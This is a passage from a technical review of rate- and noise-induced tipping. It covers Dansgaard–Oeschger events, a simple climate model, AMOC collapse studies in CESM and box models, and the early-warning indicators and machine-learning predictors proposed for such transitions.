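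Slyman and Jones also support their argument by comparing waiting times, but this evidence is weaker. They report an average time to tip of about 10 time units at ρ = 1, against more than 10¹² for noise without the ramp. The average with the ramp covers only the runs that tipped, and it mostly reflects when the ramp happened. The ramp in those runs reaches its midpoint 10 time units after the start. At ρ = 0.75 the midpoint comes after 13.3 units, and the reported time is 13 to 14. This probably also explains a result that puzzled them, that the time to tip hardly changes with the noise strength, although weak-noise theory for a fixed landscape predicts an exponential dependence. The fair comparison is between probabilities, and it shows that the effect of the ramp is as large as they claim.

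*Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system* extends the question to temporary excursions in systems with only one stable state. Deeley, Ashwin and Feudel used the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplified model of a nerve cell with a fast and a slow variable, and changed the input current at various rates. At weak noise, excursions were too rare to count directly, so they used an algorithm that repeatedly discards the runs that have made the least progress towards an excursion and restarts them from points reached by more advanced runs. Even when the current changed too slowly to cause an excursion by itself, noise was exponentially more likely to cause one than when the current was constant. They attribute this to the system's path and the threshold moving towards each other during the ramp, which is also why the barrier shrinks in the travelling frame.

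They also estimated the probability that noise keeps a system from tipping during a ramp that would otherwise tip it. Just above the critical rate, the undisturbed path passes only slightly on the wrong side of the threshold, so a small push can return it to the other side. Exactly at the critical rate, the undisturbed path ends on the threshold, so very weak noise makes tipping about as likely as not. With noise, the critical rate is the middle of a range of speeds over which tipping goes from unlikely to likely, and the range narrows as the noise weakens.

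### The abrupt warmings of the last ice age

The best-known candidates for noise-induced tipping in nature are the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, repeated jumps from a cold climate to a warmer one during the last glacial period. Isotopes in Greenland's ice record the jumps, and other climate archives show them across much of the globe. When Ditlevsen and Johnsen wrote in 2010, general circulation models could not reproduce the events, so researchers had to infer the cause from the records.

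The argument tries to rule out an approaching bifurcation as the cause of the jumps. Near the floor of a valley with recovery rate a, noise produces fluctuations with variance σ²/(2a), and each fluctuation persists for about 1/a. If a slowly changing condition were flattening the valley before each jump, a would fall, and the fluctuations would become both larger and more persistent. The ratio of variance to persistence time is σ²/2, which does not depend on a. A rise in only one of them is therefore not evidence of an approaching bifurcation, unless the noise strength also changes in just the right way.

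They first tried this on simulations of the double valley used above. In one, the forcing took the system to a fold over 900 time units, and variance and persistence both rose before the jump, which came slightly ahead of the fold. In the other, the landscape stayed fixed with σ = 0.25, and neither rose. They then did the same for the NGRIP ice core from northern Greenland. The paper gives 17 events in the last 60,000 years in its text but 25, including the end of the ice age, in a caption. None showed a significant rise in variance or persistence beforehand. They add that an earlier study by Ditlevsen and others found that the waiting times between events fit an exponential curve well, as expected if noise causes the escapes. They conclude that noise caused the jumps and that such jumps have "very limited predictability".

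The waiting times count against the 2005 proposal by Braun and others that variations in the sun's output paced the events, with a cycle of about 1,470 years. A regular pacemaker should produce intervals that cluster around that length or its multiples, whereas memoryless waits scatter widely. But an exponential curve fits any process in which independent triggers arrive at random, including heavy-tailed noise and occasional shocks. Two dozen events are also too few to tell a purely random sequence from one with a weak rhythm.

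This argument by elimination has two gaps. Ditlevsen and Johnsen acknowledge that a rise in persistence is hard to detect with statistical significance, so failing to find one in a noisy record is only limited evidence that none occurred. They also test only for a bifurcation, so their result does not rule out rate-induced tipping.

Later work has disputed that the warning signals were missing. Niklas Boers reported in 2018 that fluctuations on timescales of decades do become stronger and more persistent before several of the events in a higher-resolution record from the same ice core. That would favour a slow loss of stability. However, Ritchie and Sieber caution that testing warning signs on past events selects data from systems already known to have tipped. They cite simulations by Boettiger and Hastings in which systems that tipped purely by chance gave false signs of an approaching bifurcation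 more often than usual.

Noise and a slow change of conditions could also have acted together. In the double valley at σ = 0.2, lowering the barrier by a third shortens the average wait by a factor of about 60, even though the valley still exists. If ice sheets or ocean conditions altered the barrier, jumps would come at random moments but more often in some periods than others. Both explanations would then be partly right, and comparing how often the events occur in different background climates would be a better test than examining the record just before each one.

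## Climate evidence: the Atlantic overturning circulation and simple climate models

The climate model in which Ashwin and colleagues produced all three kinds of tipping reduces the Earth to one number, its mean surface temperature T in kelvin. Fraedrich introduced the model in 1979, and Sutera later added noise. An ocean layer 30 metres deep, which covers 70.8% of the planet, absorbs sunlight and radiates heat:

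c dT/dt = μ (I₀/4)(1 − α) − 0.62 s T⁴.

Here c is the heat capacity of the ocean layer, I₀ is the strength of the sunlight (1,366 watts per square metre) and s is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which sets how much heat a warm body radiates. The factor μ is 1 today and changes if the sun or the Earth's orbit changes. The albedo α is the share of sunlight the planet reflects. It falls with temperature as α = a − bT², because a colder Earth has more ice and reflects more sunlight, which cools it further.

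With a = 1.6927 and b = 1.690 × 10⁻⁵, this feedback gives the model a stable equilibrium (a valley) at 291.6 K (about 18 °C) and an unstable one (a hilltop) at 281.3 K (about 8 °C). A planet that cools past the hilltop keeps cooling. This is supposed to lead to an ice-covered Earth, but the model has no equilibrium there, and below about 202 K its albedo formula makes the planet reflect more sunlight than it receives.

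### A planet that freezes because it warms too late

To tip the model by speed alone, Ashwin and colleagues raise a and b together along an S-shaped curve, with values chosen to keep the valley's depth constant. The valley shifts about 12 K warmer, to 303.5 K, and the hilltop shifts to 293.5 K. The old valley floor, at 291.6 K, is then about 2 K colder than the new hilltop and lies outside the new valley, so the model has slight basin instability.

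When the rate parameter ρ is 0.18 per year, the ocean lags behind the valley but eventually catches up. At 0.19 the hilltop overtakes the ocean, and the planet freezes even though its equilibrium has only become warmer. Ashwin and colleagues estimate the critical value at about 0.185. At that rate the middle 80% of the change takes 24 years, which is close to the model's relaxation time of 26 years. This duration differs by little more than a year between the runs at 0.18 and 0.19. The formula for S-shaped ramps in the small equation gives a critical value of about 0.2 for a valley and hilltop with these positions, so the tipping does not depend on anything specific to the climate.

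In the noise run, all parameters stay fixed, and random pushes with a strength of 1 K per square root of a year drive the planet past the unstable equilibrium. Kramers' formula, which is only rough for noise this strong, gives a mean wait of about 600 years. Noise a little less than half as strong would give Sutera's characteristic time of 100,000 years. Its match with the observed average is less impressive than it looks, because a modest change in the assumed noise would have changed the predicted time by a factor of a hundred. The escape is also one-way in this version of the model, which has no stable cold state from which the planet could return.

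The bifurcation run needs different settings (a = 1.2, b = 1.04 × 10⁻⁵), which put the stable equilibrium at 274 K and the unstable one at 161 K. The sun then dims by 0.04% of its present strength per year. The system reaches the fold bifurcation after about 600 years, when the sun has lost 24% of that strength. The relaxation time at the start is only about three years, so the planet's temperature stays close to the stable equilibrium until the fold is near.

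The results depend a good deal on the settings. In the first two runs, the planet would reach the fold if sunlight fell by just 0.13%, roughly the variation over the sun's eleven-year cycle. A system that close to a fold sits in a shallow valley, so noise or rapid change can tip it more easily. The runs therefore aren't evidence that the Earth's climate could tip this way.

### A current that brings its own salt

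The best-studied candidate for rate-induced tipping in the real climate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Warm, salty surface water flows north through the Atlantic, cools in the subpolar region, becomes dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. The circulation carries about 1.5 petawatts of heat north (Soons, Grafke and colleagues, 2025, *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model*), which is a major reason for western Europe's mild climate.

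The circulation partly sustains itself, because the water it carries north is salty and salt makes water dense. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes less dense and the flow weakens further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback. According to the climate news site Carbon Brief, Stommel used a very simple model in 1961 to show that such a system can have two stable states under the same conditions, one with a strong circulation and one with a weak one.

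Most model experiments on AMOC collapse add fresh water, which is lighter than salt water, to the North Atlantic. The input is measured in sverdrups (Sv), where 1 Sv is one million cubic metres per second. Modellers usually raise it over many centuries, so that the circulation stays close to its base state, and record the level at which the circulation collapses. This procedure finds a fold but would miss a critical rate.

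### Early signs that speed matters

In 1997, Stocker and Schmittner varied how fast CO2 rose to 750 parts per million (ppm) in a climate model with three ocean basins, each averaged from west to east. The Atlantic overturning circulation shut down permanently when CO2 reached that level within 100 years, but only weakened when the rise took longer. They attributed the difference to the time heat takes to move from the top layers of the ocean into the interior. Work with a much more detailed model in 2026 gave the same explanation.

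In 2019, Alkhayuon, Ashwin and others mathematically analysed a model with five ocean boxes whose parameters came from runs of a full climate model. They found that the strong circulation loses stability when an unstable cycle closes in on it, rather than at a fold, much as the rim of the basin would in the spiral example if its radius shrank to zero. The basin of attraction therefore becomes small before freshwater input reaches its critical level, and some changes in input that stay below this level tip the circulation if they are fast enough. The ocean model in which Ritchie and colleagues found up to three critical rates belongs to the same family.

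In 2021, Lohmann and Ditlevsen added fresh water to a global ocean model, as a melting ice sheet would. The circulation survived small increases in fresh water when they were slow, but the same increases could make it collapse when they were fast. There was no well-defined critical rate, because the outcome depended on the chaotic state of the ocean when the increase began. This sensitivity reflects the fractal threshold mentioned earlier.

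Hankel (2024), in *The effect of CO2 ramping rate on the transient weakening*, forced a global climate model with CO2 instead of fresh water and isolated the effect of how fast CO2 rises. A faster rise weakened the AMOC more. This is a larger lag, which any system shows under faster forcing, and the result does not establish whether a fast rise can make the circulation collapse when a slow one would not.

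### Three speeds, one final CO2 level

Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) took up that question in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, published in *Nature Climate Change*. They used version 1 of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which couples the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land. Hankel used the same model, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

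Researchers simulated a pre-industrial climate with a constant extra 0.45 Sv of fresh water spread over the North Atlantic between 20°N and 50°N. They ran the simulation for 500 years, until it settled with a circulation of about 13 Sv. Then they raised CO2 linearly from 284.7 ppm to just over four times that level, at three different rates.

| CO2 increase per year | Length of ramp | AMOC | Global warming |
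|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | Stays strong | 5.5 °C at the end |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Collapses | 2.02 °C when the collapse begins |
| 5 ppm | 175 years | Collapses | 1.99 °C when the collapse begins |

For comparison, the concentration measured at Mauna Loa in Hawaii rose by an average of 2.6 ppm a year from 2015 to 2025.

The slow run passes 2 °C of warming without tipping and ends far beyond it. At the same CO2 level, it is warmer than the fast runs because slow feedbacks, such as melting sea ice, have time to add to the warming. As CO2 doubles, the slow run warms by 0.39 °C per century, compared with 2.95 °C in the fastest run. The planet's energy imbalance, the difference between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates, stays near 0.5 watts per square metre in the slow run. It keeps growing in the two fast runs, which means their climate is falling further behind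 equilibrium.

These results count against a single warming threshold for the AMOC. In this model, the AMOC can tip at 2 °C of warming or avoid tipping at 5.5 °C, depending on how fast the warming occurs. An earlier assessment by Armstrong McKay and others had placed the threshold at 4 °C, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C.

The three runs show only that the critical rate lies somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year. Today's rate is just above that range, and without a run at 1 or 1.5 ppm a year, it is unclear whether a moderate slowdown would prevent a collapse. Doubling the rate from 2.5 to 5 ppm a year hardly changed the warming at which the collapse began, so among fast ramps the system seems to have a warming threshold. Random variability can start a collapse in some models, and with only one run at each rate, there is no way to tell how much of the outcome was chance.

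### Water that gets lighter at the right speed

Water in the sinking region, between 40°N and 65°N, has to be as dense as the deep water it joins, or it stays near the surface. Warming makes both less dense, and the effect on the circulation depends on whether the surface and deep water lose density at the same pace.

In the slow run, heat has time to reach the interior over 1,750 years, so the threshold density for sinking falls along with the surface density, and surface water can still sink into the deep ocean. In the fast runs, the surface gets lighter much sooner than the interior. The area of surface water dense enough to sink shrinks, and the supply of new deep water falls to almost nothing about 100 years before the circulation drops below 5 Sv. By then the salt-advection feedback dominates, and fresh water accumulates in the upper 1,000 metres. The interior ocean acts much like carbon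 in the peat model, as a slow variable that lags behind the forcing.

Van Westen and colleagues find that slow warming also strengthens the circulation in some ways. Evaporation from the Atlantic increases more than rainfall does, and the winds carry some of the water vapour to other basins. The Atlantic gets saltier, and its surface receives about 0.069 Sv less fresh water for each degree of warming. Sea ice also retreats, so less of it drifts into the sinking region to melt in spring, and the open water loses more heat to the air. Around year 770 the Labrador Sea, which had been under ice, begins to mix deeply, and the AMOC strengthens by about 3 Sv.

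The salt then travels south at depth and leaves the Atlantic at its southern end, which weakens the salt-advection feedback. This whole process takes centuries, so under fast forcing the heat weakens the circulation before the salt can help. In the fast runs, sea ice in the sinking region expands for a time, according to the replies in the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the paper.

According to this file, the first version of the paper had only the slow ramp, which it compared with standard emissions scenarios. An anonymous reviewer objected that these scenarios differ from the ramp in their final level and mix of gases and aerosols as well as in speed, so the difference in outcome might have nothing to do with the rate. The reviewer suggested a fast ramp to the same final level, and the team ran two. This made the paper much stronger, because within this model the three ramps differ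 only in speed.

With the same extra fresh water, the AMOC recovers under RCP2.6, a scenario with strong emission cuts. It begins to collapse around 2110 under the middle scenario, RCP4.5, at 2.19 °C of warming, and around 2060 under the high-emission RCP8.5, at 2.78 °C. The faster scenario therefore tips the circulation at a higher temperature, the opposite of what one would expect if only speed mattered. The reply to a reviewer's question about this was that the reason is "not entirely clear" but probably lies in the different mixes of gases and aerosols.

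### How much the added fresh water decides

The experiments start with 0.45 Sv of fresh water already added, which is nine tenths of the way to the fold in this version of CESM. The fold is at about 0.5 Sv, some 65 times the present melt from the Greenland ice sheet. The energy-balance model was similarly close to its fold when the speed of change tipped it.

Without any added fresh water, CESM's AMOC does not collapse under increased CO2. With 0.18 Sv of added fresh water instead of 0.45 Sv, it recovers under RCP4.5. Van Westen and colleagues defend the larger figure as a correction for persistent errors in how climate models transport salt and fresh water in the Atlantic, which they think make the simulated AMOC more stable than the real one. Their argument is reasonable, and they acknowledge that the added flux is not itself realistic. But the size of the correction is a choice, and the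 result depends on it. If 0.18 Sv represents the real circulation better, present rates of warming may be well below the critical rate.

It is also uncertain whether the collapse lasts. The fast ramps end when CO2 reaches its final level, so they don't show what happens afterward. The emissions scenarios run to 2500 with greenhouse gases held at their 2100 levels, and the circulation stays very weak for the last 300 years. In other simulations, including some with CESM, a collapsed AMOC has recovered after several centuries under constant conditions. Van Westen and colleagues therefore use the term "AMOC collapse" instead of "tipping point", as the reviewers had urged.

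They still call the event rate-induced tipping, which is a stronger claim than "collapse". Under the definitions based on end points, a circulation that stopped for 500 years and then restarted would not have tipped, but only made a long excursion like the peat soils. The distinction would hardly matter to people in western Europe, but it matters for the theory because the runs do not show that a second stable state exists at high CO2. The existence of one under added fresh water does not establish whether there is one at high CO2.

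### Where the forcing ends and the system begins

CESM takes too much computing time for a systematic search for critical rates, so van Westen and colleagues also used a five-box model of the Atlantic. The box model has a fold at a freshwater input of 0.486 Sv in the unwarmed climate, and at 0.342 Sv when the air over the northern Atlantic is 5 °C warmer. If the input stays at 0.45 Sv while the air warms by 5 °C, the circulation passes the fold and collapses, even if the warming takes 500 years. This is ordinary bifurcation-induced tipping, and the result contradicts the slow CESM run.

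To bring the box model into line, they let the freshwater input fall by 0.04 Sv for each degree that the northern ocean warms. If the air warms by 5 °C at 0.01 °C a year, the ocean ends up 3.17 °C warmer and the input drops to about 0.32 Sv, just below the new fold, so the circulation survives. At 0.05 °C a year, the air warms by the same amount within a century, but the ocean warms too slowly to reduce the input in time, and the circulation collapses.

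In the fast run, the system crosses a fold if fresh water counts as part of the forcing. If fresh water counts as part of the system, a strong stable circulation exists at every air temperature along the way, and the system fails to track it. Van Westen and colleagues take the second view and call the collapse rate-induced, but they note that it is more complicated than the textbook case, in which the forcing is entirely external. A similar difficulty arose with the peat models.

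The anonymous reviewer at first doubted the box model, objecting that it includes the stabilising effect only because its builders prescribed it, and that on short timescales warming may bring more fresh water to the North Atlantic instead of less. The reviewer found the revised section much clearer, but the objection about short timescales still limits what we can conclude from the model about the coming decades. The model's most useful result is qualitative. If the coupling between temperature and fresh water is strong enough, the circulation can always survive warming that is slow enough, even if it reaches 10 °C.

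The paper then estimates a critical warming rate for the real world. It puts the start of the collapse at about 2.5 °C of warming in the current generation of climate models, possibly around 2060. Warming from today's 1.5 °C to that level by 2060 means an average of 0.29 °C per decade, which the paper takes as the critical rate. This is within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36 °C per decade. But 0.29 °C per decade is only the average rate along one path that is expected to tip, so a slower path might tip as well.

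Jenny Mecking of Britain's National Oceanography Centre, who was not involved in the research, told Live Science that the study alone is "not enough to establish bounds on the rate of CO2 change" that would prevent a collapse (*The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*).

### When faster forcing saves the circulation

Soons and colleagues, including van Westen and Dijkstra, who also wrote the CESM paper, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion with a closely related box model. In their experiments, the freshwater input rises past the fold at 0.486 Sv, peaks and returns to its starting value. The circulation collapses if this pulse is too slow, but recovers if a pulse with the same peak is faster.

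| Peak above the fold | Longest time above the fold before the circulation fails to recover | Weakest circulation on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 Sv | 58 years | 7.2 Sv |
| 0.02 Sv | 21 years | 5.7 Sv |
| 0.05 Sv | 3.4 years | 3.6 Sv |
| 0.15 Sv | about 4 months | below 0.4 Sv |

Part of the reason is that the faster overshoot is shorter, as with the tilted fold. Another part is the subtropical gyre, a wind-driven horizontal circulation that carries salt north alongside the overturning. The gyre carries more salt when the difference in salinity between the tropics and the north is larger. A sudden dose of fresh water creates a large difference at once, so the gyre responds strongly. A gradual dose lets the northern water freshen while the gyre is still sluggish, and by the time the gyre responds, the overturning has lost too much of its own salt supply.

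Small overshoots behave differently because they can last for decades, which gives other parts of the ocean time to adjust. The tropics, for example, build up salt that later helps the circulation recover. A closer coupling between air and sea temperatures makes the circulation more resilient to long, gentle overshoots but less resilient to short, large ones. The coupling weakens a stabilizing effect, in which a weaker circulation carries less heat north and so leaves the water there colder and denser.

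Warming pulses give the same pattern. In the model, the fold is at 2.78 °C of warming over the northern Atlantic. A pulse that peaks 1 °C above the fold avoids tipping only if it spends less than about three years beyond it. For the largest peaks, this limit approaches 0.4 years.

The model can support the order of the outcomes, with faster pulses safer than slower ones of the same height, but its durations are not forecasts. By the paper's formula, the critical pulse that peaks 0.15 Sv above the fold adds as much fresh water to the north as a flow of about 0.11 Sv lasting one year. Greenland loses that much at its present rate in roughly 14 years, and it is hard to believe that the real AMOC is so fragile.

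This doesn't contradict the CESM result, because the two experiments force the circulation differently. In CESM, CO2 rises and stays high, but the strong state exists throughout, and a slower rise gives the ocean time to follow it. In the box model, the forcing goes past the point where the strong state exists, and faster forcing shortens the time spent there. The S-shaped boundary of the tilted fold includes both cases. Which case applies to the real Atlantic depends on whether warming will push it past a fold, which nobody knows.

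These pulses are symmetric, like those of Ritchie and colleagues, but human emissions are unlikely to follow that pattern. CO2 can rise quickly, but making it fall at the same speed would require removing carbon from the air on an enormous scale. Soons and colleagues mention such methods, along with reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, as reasons to study overshoots. In practice, their result is stronger evidence for the value of reversing quickly after crossing a threshold than for any benefit of warming fast.

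### Whether the circulation would collapse at all

Some researchers doubt that the AMOC can shut down completely under realistic conditions. In the *Peer Review File*, another reviewer contrasts the CESM result with a 2025 study in Nature by Baker and others. Baker and others argue that winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface, and that this water has to sink again somewhere. Unless a new overturning circulation forms in the Pacific, some of it must keep sinking in the Atlantic, so the AMOC would weaken but not stop.

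The disagreement is partly about terminology, since one group would call a circulation of a few sverdrups a collapse and the other would call it a weakened but continuing AMOC. Van Westen and colleagues use the word "collapse", but they note in their reply to the reviewer that the circulation does not fall to zero under RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, whereas a collapsed state of 0 Sv does exist under pre-industrial conditions. They mention Pacific overturning as a possible contributor and leave it for later work.

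A review led by Dijkstra (2026), *Multi-Stability of the Present-Day Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, weighs the arguments for and against the AMOC having two stable states today and concludes that it does, based on evidence that has grown over the last few years. Dijkstra and van Westen co-wrote this review, the CESM study and the overshoot study, so the three works are not independent. CESM itself has only one stable state in a pre-industrial climate without added fresh water. Confidence in the collapse at 2.5 ppm a year therefore depends heavily on accepting that this is a model error and that the added 0.45 Sv corrects it.

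## What warning these transitions give

Most methods for predicting tipping rely on critical slowing down, in which a system close to a fold takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In the small equation, dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, the recovery rate at the valley floor is 2√μ, so it falls to zero as μ does. Noise constantly disturbs every real system, so slower recovery shows up in an ordinary record of measurements.

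It shows up in the two statistics that Ditlevsen and Johnsen checked in the Greenland ice core, variance and persistence. If a is the recovery rate, σ the noise strength and Δt the time between measurements, then near the valley floor

variance = σ²/(2a)

correlation between successive measurements = e^(−aΔt).

When recovery is slow, disturbances pile up before they fade, so the variance grows. Each measurement also resembles the previous one more closely, so the correlation (usually called autocorrelation) rises towards 1. For measurements 0.1 time units apart:

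| μ | Recovery rate | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25σ² | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.5σ² | 0.98 |

Researchers subtract the slow trend from a record, calculate both statistics in a sliding window, and check whether they rise. This takes a lot of data. The relative error of a variance measured over a window of length T is about √(2/(aT)), which is 10% for a window of 200 relaxation times and 45% for one of 10. A doubling of the variance would be obvious in the longer window but easy to miss in the shorter one.

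### Why the signals can be absent

As λ rises in the small equation, the recovery rate at the valley floor stays at 2 whether or not the system tips. Ashwin and colleagues therefore saw no reason to assume that variance and autocorrelation would usefully predict rate-induced tipping.

When noise tips a system under fixed conditions, its variance and autocorrelation stay constant until the final series of random pushes drives it out of its current state. This is why Ditlevsen and Johnsen interpreted the absence of warning signals as evidence that noise caused the transitions.

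In *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022), Rodal, Krumscheid and colleagues accept that nobody can predict a noise-induced transition from a single record, and aim instead to recognise one as soon as possible after it has started. They applied their indicator to a simulated Atlantic circulation (AMOC) that noise had tipped, and several of the indicator's high values came when the circulation was already between its two stable states.

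### A signal that comes late

A system that follows a moving valley sits partway up the side, where the valley curves less, so it recovers more slowly than the frozen system, which rests at the floor. Under a steady drift r, its recovery rate is 2√(μ − r). With μ = 1, the variance is therefore twice its value without drift when r = 0.75 and ten times that value when r = 0.99. If the drift speeds up slowly enough, the approach to the critical rate gives the same warning signals as the approach to a fold.

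Most ramps speed up too quickly for autocorrelation and variance to give early warning. In their paper on warning indicators, Ritchie and Sieber added noise of strength 0.13 to a ramp of height 3. They set the rate parameter to 1.25, just below the critical value of 4/3, so that the system could not tip without noise, and about 36% of runs tipped. When the ramp was half complete and at its steepest, the autocorrelation had only just started to rise, and the variance rose noticeably only afterwards.

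The steady-drift formula does not apply at that moment, because the drift speed of 2.8 makes μ − r negative. The recovery rate at the system's actual position is −2(x + λ), which is 2 before the ramp. Along the undisturbed path it falls to about 0.05 at time zero and then becomes negative, so neighbouring states move apart for a little over two time units.

The variance takes time to respond because disturbances have to accumulate. In a linear estimate, it is only about twice its resting value at time zero, when recovery has almost vanished, and about seven times its resting value half a time unit later.

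Tipping also happens late, most often at about t = 1.5, when the ramp is almost over and three relaxation times have passed since the autocorrelation started to rise. Ritchie and Sieber conclude that the indicators can still give forewarning, but Rodal and colleagues interpret the same result as a sign that the indicators may not detect tipping until after it has occurred.

The delay is useful only while stopping the ramp would still help. If the ramp stopped at t = 0, the system would be one unit from the hilltop, too far for noise of this strength to plausibly overcome. At t = 0.5 the distance is about a third of a unit, roughly twice the typical spread between runs. At t = 0.75 the spread exceeds the distance, so stopping comes too late for many runs. The useful part of the delay is therefore about one relaxation time. In a system with the same proportions and the simple climate model's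 26-year relaxation time, escapes would peak almost 80 years after the signal began, but there would be only about 25 years to act on it.

Weaker noise lengthens the delay between the steepest point of the ramp and the escape, while with strong noise and fast ramps there is little or no delay. Ritchie and Sieber expect a similar delay for other ramps of this general shape, but they studied only one state variable and leave open what happens if the forcing reverses.

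A larger practical obstacle is that these statistics describe the whole distribution of possible runs at each moment, whereas an observer has one record. The middle 80% of this ramp takes 2.3 relaxation times, and a variance measured over that window has an error of about 90%. The base state also moves three units during the ramp, almost 50 times the usual size of the fluctuations. If the observer's estimate of the trend missed even 5% of that movement, the remaining trend would be larger than the fluctuations.

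The signals can also rise when the system does not tip, because a slower ramp still pushes it part of the way up the slope. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulations of a noisy oscillator, variance and autocorrelation increased both in the runs that tipped and in those that did not.

### Predictors that learn from simulations

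Several groups have tried to replace the two statistics with methods that learn what the approach to tipping looks like. They usually score a method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen run that tips than to a randomly chosen run that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A score below 0.5 means the method tends to rank safe runs as more dangerous than runs that tip.

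In 2024 Huang, Bathiany, Ashwin and Boers published a deep-learning method for rate-induced tipping that estimates the probability of tipping from a single series of measurements. Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, compared it with their own model, TipPFN, which is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots. Along with the series being assessed, TipPFN can take up to three example runs of the same system as input and use them without retraining.

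Sevinchan and colleagues trained TipPFN on about a million simulated tasks. In each task, a small random system drove a larger network of noisy variables. A changing parameter moved the small system towards a fold or one of two other bifurcations, or kept it away from them. TipPFN learned to estimate the distance to the bifurcation, on a scale from 1 at the start to 0 at the bifurcation. The training data contained no rate-induced tipping.

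On new runs of the kinds of system it had trained on, TipPFN scored between 0.86 and 0.88 without example runs and about 0.95 with two. The variance trend scored between 0.54 and 0.64. Rate-induced tipping was harder. The following scores are averages over several lead times before the event, and all four systems are simulations:

| Simulated system | Variance trend | Huang and others | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
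|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramped fold system | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Bautin oscillator | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Peat soil | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| AMOC box model | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.91 |

The variance trend does worse than guessing in all four systems. In the AMOC box model it ranks the safe run above the dangerous one in nearly three quarters of the pairs. Without examples, TipPFN also does much worse than guessing in two of the systems. This is understandable, because the distance to a bifurcation has no clear meaning when no bifurcation is involved. Two example runs raise its score to between 0.67 and 0.91, although in the peat soil they lower the score.

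The examples are therefore essential, but hard to get. They come from the same system under different forcing, and are most informative if the system tipped in some of them. A laboratory can repeat an experiment until it has such runs, but nobody has a record of the present AMOC collapsing. Examples for the AMOC would have to come from a climate model, so the warning could be no more reliable than the model's simulation of a collapse.

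The low scores probably understate how well the method of Huang and others works. The method needs at least 500 measurements, but the test records had at most 128, so Sevinchan and colleagues resampled or padded the records and reported the variant that did best. A comparison on records of 500 or more measurements would be fairer.

Nathaniel and colleagues instead use the Koopman operator, which describes a nonlinear system through quantities, calculated from its state, that evolve linearly. In practice, they fit a linear rule that predicts the next values of a list of such quantities from their current values. Their warning signal is the residual, the part of the next values that the rule fails to predict. Near a fold, the residual grows for the same reasons as the variance. For rate-induced tipping, they add the forcing to the list and prove that the residual then has a lower bound, which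 grows with the part of the base state's movement that the rule does not capture.

The proof does not make the residual a reliable warning, and the same paper gives a counterexample. Suppose the state changes by xₙ₊₁ = axₙ + uₙ, with a between 0 and 1, while the forcing u rises by r at every step. The system settles into a constant lag of r/(1 − a)² behind its moving equilibrium, and this lag can be arbitrarily large. But the rule is already linear, so the fit is exact and the residual stays at zero. The method therefore detects that its description is incomplete, which often accompanies a loss of tracking but is not the same thing.

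In simulations of rate-induced tipping in a ramped fold system, a Bautin oscillator and an AMOC box model, its residual separated tipping runs from safe ones better than variance and autocorrelation did. However, the two groups of runs differed only in the speed of the forcing. In the fold system, for example, every tipping run had a rate parameter of 1.25 and every safe run 0.625. The method receives the forcing as an input, while the ordinary statistics do not. A rule based only on the speed of the forcing would have separated the groups perfectly. A harder test would use runs at the same speed, near the critical rate, some of which tip because of noise.

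Nathaniel and colleagues come closer to this with ten runs of a full climate model under one emissions scenario. In two of them, the circulation moved to a much weaker state. The residual rose strongly around 2150 in those two runs and stayed small in the other eight. The extra input was the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait, which an earlier study had already linked to the weakening in these same runs. The signal therefore depends on choosing an informative input beforehand, and two collapses are a small sample. They also concede that in the box model the rise would be hard to interpret without safe runs for comparison, which are normally unavailable for a real system.

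Rodal and colleagues use simpler statistics. In each window, their indicator compares how well models with different lengths of memory fit the data. A model with a short memory is enough for a system near a stable state, so a better fit from models with longer memory counts as instability. The indicator runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning less stability.

In Rodal and colleagues' rate-induced test, the flow of fresh water into a simulated Atlantic increases for 100 years, stays at a level short of the bifurcation for 400 years and then declines. The circulation recovers if the decline takes 280 years and collapses if it takes 320. The indicator rose between years 350 and 500 in the run that collapsed but not in the run that recovered, and they suggest that the rise could be a sign of approaching tipping.

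That interpretation can't be right, because both runs have the same forcing until year 500 and differ only in their random noise. The indicator either failed to detect a real instability in one run or falsely signaled one in the other. It also rose between years 600 and 750 in the run that recovered, and Rodal and colleagues acknowledge that this rise might be a false signal.

### Real records

Rodal and colleagues tested their indicator only on simulations. The other two groups, which have several members in common, also used real data.

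Sevinchan and colleagues tested TipPFN on brain recordings from epilepsy patients, on populations of water fleas that died out, and on a laboratory system that begins to oscillate. Given two example runs, it scored 0.82 on the seizures and 0.83 on the extinctions, but its 0.52 on the oscillations was no better than guessing. In a separate comparison, a method designed for bifurcations that start an oscillation did well on the laboratory system.

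They also applied TipPFN to six individual records without any examples. In data from before a power blackout, it indicated instability two minutes before the failure became apparent, and it dated the collapse of a cyanobacteria population to within about a week. Nathaniel and colleagues used five records, including the 1996 western American blackout, voice onset in artificial vocal folds, and the end of Earth's ice-free greenhouse period. They report that in several of these records the residual gave earlier or more accurate signals than variance.

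Single records of this kind are weak evidence because almost all of them end in a known transition, so they do not show how often a method would warn of a transition in a system that does not tip. Neither group presents any of its real records as a case of rate-induced tipping, so the evidence that these methods can anticipate it comes from simulations, in which the equations, the forcing and the moment of tipping are all known.

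### What to monitor instead

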